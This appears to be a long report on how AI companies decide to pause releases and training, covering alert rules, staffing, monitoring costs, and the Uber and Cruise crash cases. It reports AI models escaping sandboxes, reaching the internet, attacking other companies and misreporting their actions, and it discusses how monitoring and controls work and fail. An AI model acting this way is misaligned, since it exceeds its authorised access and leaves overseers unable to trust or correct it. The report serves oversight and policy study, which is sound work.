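OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the company's leaders, so it cannot stop a release if they disagree. The 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone he chooses, and lets the board reverse that decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could also delay a release.

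OpenAI has since given more people the power to refuse a training run. In guidelines from September 2026, it calls the safety documentation for an advanced training run a safety case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. The reviewers are all executives of the same company, so the veto protects better against one person's misjudgement than against commercial pressure on all of them.

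The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust had no veto over a release, but it can choose a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive.

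Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 relies on internal councils of senior staff. When a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, the relevant council has to approve the plan for dealing with it. If the council refuses, the company can't proceed without breaking its own rules.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates; the board can reverse the decision |
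| OpenAI: start or continue an advanced training run | Author of the written dissent | Senior reviewers, each with a veto |
| OpenAI: pause after a severe alert | None required | The safety, security and research staff who receive the page |
| Anthropic: release a model (2025 policy) | Staff and outside experts who comment on the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind: respond to a dangerous capability | Teams that test the model | Councils of senior staff |

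Most of these arrangements suit decisions that take days or weeks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, nine of which set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. The nine common elements METR identifies don't include the authority of whoever is on duty overnight.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 30-minute rule fills that gap by requiring the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within that time that a severe alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what happens before the half hour begins. Simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely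 violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof since June 27, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. They would now need a reason to let it continue. That makes pausing easier for a junior employee, who doesn't have to predict a disaster or accuse a colleague of carelessness.

The rule also gives people who want a run to continue a motive to declare alerts false. OpenAI could guard against this by recording who cleared each alert and on what evidence, and having someone from another team check a sample every month.

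An incident on Sunday, September 20, 2026 tested the new arrangements. A research model in training, which was not supposed to have internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, which was about two hours late if the 30-minute limit applied.

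The model did little damage, as it mostly asked the chatbot for help with its task and got unhelpful answers. But the delay shows how an automatic stop can weaken human authority. A responder who expects the automatic stop to end dangerous runs may assume that a run still going isn't dangerous. The alert should therefore show whether the automatic stop has worked, and the 30-minute limit should apply either way.

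The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did better in July. When its monitoring detected that an OpenAI model had acted outside a test, the institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The decision may have been easier because the institute had no product waiting for the results, but one case of each kind is weak evidence for that.

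OpenAI now relies more on automatic stops. Its September guidelines require a run to pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. 日本時事新聞 reports that since November a research job also stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. The clearest cases therefore no longer depend on a responder brave enough to stop the run, but the failure on September 20 is a good reason to keep such a person on duty.

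### When a pause is worth its cost

Whether to pause depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody pauses, *r* the share of that loss a pause would avert, and *C* the cost of pausing. On average, a pause averts a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the lowest chance of real danger that justifies a pause, *C* / (*r* × *L*). Suppose a pause costs $1 million (*C*), the possible loss is $200 million (*L*), and pausing would avert half of it (*r* = 0.5). The threshold is then $1 million / (0.5 × $200 million), or 1%. A responder who is 98% sure that an alert is false should still pause, because the remaining 2% chance of danger is above the threshold.

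Pausing for an alert that is probably false feels wrong to most people, because nearly all such pauses turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a company gets 100 alerts, each with a 2% chance of being real, and two of them are. Pausing for all 100 costs $100 million and prevents $200 million in losses, but an executive who judges each pause by its outcome will count 98 of them as mistakes.

OpenAI's half hour of checking can improve on this. Suppose the responders can clear 90 of the 98 false alarms in that time, at negligible cost, and the delay lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.45.

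| Policy | Pauses | Cost of pauses | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pause at every alert | 100 | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Check for 30 minutes, then pause if still unsure | 10 | $10 million | $180 million | $170 million |

The result depends on how fast the harm spreads. If an agent can do most of its damage in half an hour, so that *r* falls to 0.2, checking first averts only $80 million of harm, for a net gain of $70 million. Pausing at every alert would then be better, so an automatic stop makes sense for that kind of danger.

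So far the calculation has counted everybody's losses equally, but the person who decides may not. If an agent breaks into a hospital supplier, most of the harm falls on the supplier and its patients, while the cost of a pause falls on the team that was about to launch. The threshold rises accordingly:

| Who decides | Loss they would bear | Cost of the pause to them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
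| Someone who counts everyone's losses | $200 million | $1 million | 1% |
| A company that would bear a tenth of the loss | $20 million | $1 million | 10% |
| A product team that would bear a hundredth of the loss | $2 million | $1 million | 100% |
| The same team, if the company pays for nearly all of the pause | $2 million | $20,000 | 2% |

Even if the product team in the third row were certain that the alarm was real, it would only break even by pausing, according to its own accounting. Without being callous, its members may sincerely find reasons to think the alarm is false, because everything they can measure favors continuing.

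The last row shows the cheapest remedy. Leaders can pay for safety pauses from a central budget and automatically delay the launch by the length of any pause, so that pausing doesn't count against the team. They can also give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

Another approach is to make the team bear more of the loss. OpenAI's September guidelines partly do this by making the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. That should make leaders more careful before a run, but it could also tempt them to play down an incident. The reviews should therefore penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

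Leaders can also go too far in protecting the person who decides whether to pause. A safety officer who bears none of the losses from a pause may stop work over trivial alerts, until colleagues start looking for ways around the alerts. Showing the officer the losses each pause caused, without punishing them for it, would help.

No one can measure *p* or *L* well for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before, and if *L* is large enough, the formula justifies pausing for almost anything. The formula is more useful for identifying where people disagree. Two executives arguing about a pause may agree that the alarm is probably false and differ only over how much harm would follow if it were real.

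### What leaders did when they had to choose

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed whatever they told it, including bad decisions and delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. The leaders relied on the test and trial results and launched the update, which the company later called the wrong decision.

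Postponing a routine update by a week would have harmed OpenAI little, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so even a small chance that the testers were right justified a delay. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since testers probably have some complaint about most updates. Still, OpenAI had asked experts for their impressions but had no rule for what to do if these conflicted with the measurements. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative.

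In April 2026, Anthropic held off on a public release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. OpenAI chose tiered access for a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and one of its product managers called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

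Anthropic said its written policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, so its leaders made that decision on their own judgement. They gave up revenue, though probably less than it seems, because the restriction brought publicity and the selected organisations included large potential customers. The product was also working as intended, and the leaders did not have to decide within minutes.

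OpenAI's two-week training pause, which began in late July 2026, was a harder decision and came after the harm. It covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the company's latest models intended for release. Product work and some other research continued. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI said the delays came at "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used just to investigate the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

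OpenAI then had to apply its written policy. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards for a model at that level, even during development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It did so without proof that Astra had reached the level, so here too the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to continue.

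On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and in the same announcement judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. The policy had led to a delay of several weeks and a lot of security work, which is much better than nothing. But OpenAI's leaders had decided how dangerous the model was, which safeguards it needed and whether they were sufficient, while a release depended on the answers.

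Less than three weeks later, the research model reached the chatbot. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face break-in were insufficient. On September 25 OpenAI announced a second, broader pause covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Such statements from leaders are useful because staff who think of pauses as routine will find it easier to ask for one.

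Three days later OpenAI postponed another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

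Of these decisions, this one comes closest to what OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. Employees had doubts about a model that was more persistent at completing tasks, and the company held it back before it could hurt anyone. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when it would presumably have preferred to promote a new model. However, its president was due at a White House event on AI the same day as the conference, and the company had just disclosed a series of embarrassing incidents, so a launch would have carried unusual political risks. A similar delay without those risks would be stronger evidence that staff concerns can stop a release.

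Restarting deserves as much scrutiny as stopping. Zinner asks whether the company that lost control of a model should be the only one to decide when it is safe to try again, and whether outside auditors will see the evidence before that decision. OpenAI decided to begin a new training run rather than resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. It restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, less than a week after announcing the pause, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI could have asked for such a review before restarting, though this would have lengthened the pause.

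### Weaker promises to pause

AI companies were making fewer firm promises to pause even as OpenAI was learning to do so. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, in which it had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new version it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A careless competitor can therefore give OpenAI a reason to lower its own standard, although OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

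Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing on its own. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models.

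Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. On this argument, *r* in the formula is close to zero, because a pause by one company averts hardly any of the harm, and *C* is very large.

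This argument is serious for dangers that any leading company could cause, such as a model that helps terrorists make a virus. If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, a pause by Anthropic delays the danger by a month at most. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, stopping them would have ended the attack regardless of what Anthropic or Google was doing. A company could therefore drop its promise to pause while rivals continue, and still promise unconditionally to stop any run it can't control.

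Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The old promise had some value even if Anthropic might have broken it, because employees and journalists could have pointed to the exact sentence. It is difficult to accuse a company of breaking a promise that depends on its leaders' opinion of whether they are ahead.

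Supporters of the new policy can argue that a promise nobody expects a company to keep does more harm than an honest, weaker one. The events of August 2026 partly support them, because companies' written commitments did not reliably predict their conduct. OpenAI paused, although it had loosened its policy a year earlier. According to Axios, Anthropic, long seen as the more cautious of the two, maintained that a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It may have been right about those safeguards, but outsiders had little way to check.

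Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed a standard with no fixed delay. She wrote on X that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety requirements, whether by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the time companies take will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

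Companies could reduce the market pressure by pausing under the same conditions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed this in a company post on November 30, 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If rivals kept to such an agreement, each company would lose less by pausing, and the pause would prevent more harm. But agreements between competitors to slow down carry legal risks, and TechSpot reports that Altman's earlier support for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

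## What resources does readiness take?

Responders can stop a dangerous run within half an hour only if one of them is awake to read the alert, the stop command works and other alerts don't delay them. Leaders have to set aside people and computer chips for this before an incident, when both could be used to build the next product. A shortage is easy to overlook because it may cause no visible trouble for months.

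| What the company pays for | What a shortage looks like |
|---|---|
| Responders at all hours | One person covers the night after a full day's work, and weekend alerts wait until Monday |
| Monitoring | The tool works, but the company doesn't run it on some kinds of research |
| Tools that can end a run | Nobody knows whether the stop command works on the largest jobs |
| Testing time before launch | Testers get the final model days before the launch and finish after it |
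| Computing power for safety work | Safety researchers wait for chips while product teams get theirs |
| Training | Two people know how to shut a system down, and one is on holiday |
| Reserved time for repairs | Faults from the last drill are still open when the next one begins |

Monitoring is the clearest example of companies having a tool but not using it everywhere. OpenAI did not run its software for reading its models' reasoning on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic has admitted that Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

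Wider coverage is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it watches. At that rate, the $4 million to $15 million in computing power that OpenAI probably spent investigating the break-in would have paid to monitor $20 million to $75 million of model activity. The comparison is rough, because the overhead varies widely between workloads and nobody knew beforehand which evaluations would go wrong.

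Repairs also take capacity from other work. In mid-August, a month after the break-in, OpenAI was still holding back many jobs involving its Astra model until engineers could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first, which was sensible because it needed the results to decide whether the other jobs could resume.

### How many people do the alerts need?

Suppose a company wants two people on call at all hours, with each person serving only one week in six. It needs 12 people, working in pairs. Each is on call for about nine weeks a year and does other work the rest of the time. If six of them leave, the remaining six each serve one week in three.

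On-call staff can sleep with a phone by the bed as long as alerts are rare. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them raise a false alarm. If each of those 100 false alarms takes 30 minutes to clear, they take 50 staff hours a day, more than two on-call people could cover even by working around the clock. Clearing them seven days a week would take about nine full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

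Understaffing would also undermine a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit. The company would pause harmless runs because nobody had had time to open the alerts. Managers might then blame the rule and weaken it instead of adding the responders the company needed.

Too many false alarms can also make people less careful with real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. A responder who has opened 300 alerts and found nothing expects to find nothing in the next one, and may rush the check or skip a step. This isn't necessarily laziness, because if 99% of alerts are false, someone who dismisses every one without looking will be right 99% of the time.

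The company can make its monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss more real events. Suppose that one of the 100,000 daily runs is truly dangerous, and engineers can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Dangerous runs flagged | False alarms a day | Staff hours a day on false alarms | Dangerous runs missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Strict | 70% | 10 | 5 | 30 |

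Over 100 days, the sensitive setting takes 4,500 more staff hours than the strict one and flags 25 more dangerous runs. That is 180 hours, or about a month of one person's work, for each extra run, which is worthwhile if the run would have broken into another company. But this assumes that responders recognise real alerts. If fatigue leads them to dismiss a third of those alerts, the sensitive setting catches only about 63% of dangerous runs, which is worse than the strict setting with rested staff. A company that buys a more sensitive monitor without hiring people to answer its alerts can therefore end up less safe.

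OpenAI tries to avoid this choice with automated investigators, which use computing power to save staff time but can also make mistakes. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools used to review agents' records were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. A company that relies on such tools still needs people to check a sample of what the tools dismiss.

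### Uber's test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and examined what Uber had and had not paid for.

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It switched between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement with each switch. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to then hold back hard braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the human operator take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four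 seconds to react, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Until the previous autumn, the car would have carried two operators. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it told investigators that using one operator allowed it to put more test cars on the road. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she picked up her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two operators.

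Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, including 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Yet it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations did that job in addition to his own, without experience in safety management.

Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those violations should have prompted regular checks of everyone else, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator in the Tempe crash before the crash.

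The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had led to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to guard against their inattention, all of which contributed to the crash. It also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's decisions were more dangerous together than separately. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere, and had delayed its own braking to limit false alarms. Both decisions relied on an alert human, and Uber then reduced the number of humans from two to one. AI companies can make the same mistake if one team loosens a sandbox because it expects monitoring to catch any trouble, while another cuts the night shift because it believes the sandbox is secure.

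The lone operator also had a job that people do badly. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails, a problem called automation complacency. People who respond to alerts at an AI company can suffer from both this and alert fatigue, since a shift may bring many false alarms and almost no real incidents. Hiring more people helps only if the company also checks that they stay attentive, for instance with occasional test alerts.

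Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months, longer than the five months or so in which it had saved money by putting only one operator in each car. When testing resumed, each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber cut the time an operator could spend in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, led by someone with long experience in safety management, and let any employee ask to halt testing.

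The NTSB said only that these measures began to address the problems. Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so there was little evidence of how the measures would work at the old scale. No one can be sure that a second operator would have saved Herzberg, but the operator would have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

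OpenAI did the opposite in July 2026, merging its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A merger can help if it brings safety staff into decisions earlier. But it also has one executive divide people and chips between making models more capable and making them safer, so safety staff need someone outside that line of management to appeal to.

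### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power researchers need for experiments on large models. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, called the promise "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", despite expressing deep doubts about the research plan.

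OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the normal quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

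Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented not getting chips that every team wanted. But OpenAI did not answer his request for comment, and the sources agreed on the main point, though they disagreed on others, such as when the shortage began.

The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units in the first year, or 5 (a quarter of the 20), or just 1 or 2, with most of the rest in the fourth year. On that last reading, nobody could have shown until 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. The phrase "to date" also tied the 20% to the computing power secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as OpenAI bought more chips.

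In August 2024, Sam Altman made a broader promise that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to a Time profile of Leike reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The percentage applies to all of the company's current computing resources. But "safety efforts" could include anything from research on controlling future models to filtering abusive messages in ChatGPT, so a company could keep such a promise by relabelling work it already does.

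Influence inside the company mattered as well as wording. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its chips. He stopped working with the team after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Safety work needs a budget that stays in place when its main defender leaves. The board could set a minimum in chip hours and require managers to get its approval before going below it.

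### Time to test

Money can't easily replace testing time before a launch, because some problems emerge only after people have used a model for a while. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless", and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

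Calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing. Software can now run tests in an afternoon that people once spent weeks doing by hand, and a minor update needs less testing than a new model. But faster computers don't help an expert who needs several days to decide whether a model's odd answers form a pattern. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts.

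Testers also need to finish early enough for the company to act on their results. If they report a serious problem the night before a launch, the company has to choose between an expensive delay and an unsafe release. Leaders can avoid much of that pressure by scheduling a gap between the end of testing and the launch, and by not announcing the launch date until testers have reported.

### What OpenAI moved in August 2026

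After the break-in, OpenAI put considerably more resources into safety. It assigned staff to security, safety and alignment, and told Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) that it was increasing the computing power used to understand how its systems reason and act. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. According to The Deep View, Altman told Heath that significant computing power and a significant number of researchers had moved to alignment research and monitoring.

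None of these accounts gives the number of people or chips moved, or how long they will stay. The shift was probably real, because the two-week training pause freed both chips and engineers. It may not last, because managers will want those people back once the largest training runs resume. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures, if done well, were "probably enough" for the current generation of agents, but asked how OpenAI would keep up as models improve (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

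OpenAI's published figure for monitoring is 20% of the computing power used by the model activity it monitors. If that activity uses a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring uses 5% of the total. Readers could easily confuse the 20% figure with OpenAI's earlier promises.

### Figures that outsiders could check

OpenAI has published more about its readiness than it had before the break-in. It has disclosed the cost of monitoring, which runs require it, its 30-minute limit and how quickly it can stop a research job. These are mostly rules and targets, and they don't show how many people are available to meet them.

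Questionnaires don't necessarily fill that gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, has asked whether they log and analyse what models do inside the company. A company can truthfully answer yes even if only one overworked engineer reads the results. According to eWeek, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told The Verge that it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a company is sincere about safety.

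These figures would make a claim of adequate resources much easier to check:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Responders on duty at each hour of the week, including holidays | Whether nights and weekends have enough cover |
| Alerts per responder per shift, and the share that were false | Whether responders are overloaded |
| Typical and longest time from an alert to a decision | Whether the company keeps to its own time limit |
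| Share of runs with access to tools that monitors cover | Whether some research goes unwatched |
| Chip hours used for safety research, and the company's total | Whether it keeps a promise such as 20% |
| Days between testers receiving the final model and its launch | Whether testing can still affect the decision |
| Number of overdue safety repairs, and the age of the oldest | Whether other work keeps displacing repairs |

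A company could publish most of these figures before a law requires it, though it would have good reasons to keep some private. An attacker could use information about which nights have the fewest staff on call, and a rival could learn something from the total number of chip hours. The company could show the sensitive figures to an auditor and publish only ratios, such as the share of chip hours used for safety research, along with its definition of safety research.

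Averages can hide the worst days, so the auditor should also see records from the busiest week of the year. The auditor could then pick a past Sunday at random and compare the staff roster with that night's alert log.

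## What happens when a company admits a mistake?

An auditor can compare a roster with an alert log and see that a company was slow to respond one Sunday, but only the people on duty can explain why. Software companies often collect such explanations in a blameless postmortem, a written account of a failure that focuses on causes in systems rather than on who was at fault. The writers assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why a bad decision looked sensible at the time.

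### Inside a postmortem

John Allspaw, then a senior engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, explained Etsy's practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers whose actions contributed to an accident described what they did and when, and what they had seen, expected and assumed. Etsy promised not to punish them for it, because an engineer who expects punishment leaves out details.

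A postmortem begins with a timeline. A good one records what happened and what each person knew at each moment, because readers who know the ending will otherwise wonder how anyone missed the signs. The postmortem then lists the contributing causes, usually several. "The on-call staff misjudged the alert" may be true of OpenAI's decision on June 27, but it only faults the staff. "Nobody had told the staff which behaviours they must report" is more useful because it identifies something the company can fix. Each repair then needs an owner, a deadline and a later check that it worked, as in the review of Alder's drill.

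Managers can misuse the word "blameless" to keep their own decisions out of the postmortem. If an executive cut the night shift from two people to one, investigators have to list that among the causes, even if they don't call the executive careless. If somebody may have acted recklessly, a separate group should handle discipline, so that witnesses don't see every question as a step towards dismissal.

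An internal postmortem can include names, trade secrets, unrepaired flaws and guesses, and its readers can change the system that failed. Lawyers and communications staff usually review a public postmortem, which has to leave some of this out, but it reaches customers, regulators and rivals, who can check whether they have the same problem. In a public postmortem, a company risks describing its systems in detail while saying little about its managers. In the technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI included chapters on lessons for security and for alignment but explained the decision of June 27 in one sentence.

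### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a self-driving car company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), got into serious trouble over facts that more than 100 of its employees knew. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

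Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators after the incident, and published the firm's report, which reconstructs the night almost hour by hour (Cruise, 2024).

More than 200 employees joined a virtual "war room" during the night and the next day. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the other driver, and executives became preoccupied with correcting them. "We are under siege," one wrote. The car's full video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until more than four hours later, after it had processed the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

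By about 7 a.m. the most senior executives knew that the car had not stopped immediately. They decided not to correct the company's press statement, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Well into the afternoon, press staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

Staff preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, noted that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". They planned to play the video and answer questions, but not to raise the dragging themselves. An engineer played the video from home over a failing internet connection. Two participants recalled that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise took the same approach with everyone it briefed that day:

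| Audience | What happened on October 3 | How it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Cruise told them the car had stopped immediately | A local politician told Forbes, which published it on October 6 |
| NHTSA | The video failed, and nobody mentioned the dragging | From the full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nobody mentioned the dragging, and the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played | From another government agency |
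| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly | They saw it and asked about it |

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a lawyer who did know suggested changes to the wording without adding it. A week later the paralegal filed an update that no lawyer had reviewed, saying there was nothing new. Cruise first disclosed the dragging to NHTSA in writing in its third report, in November, after GM pressed it to.

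Quinn Emanuel concluded that there had been "no captain of the ship" at Cruise. The company had a playbook for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said colleagues had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within 24 hours, so staff did not discuss with each other what each regulator had understood.

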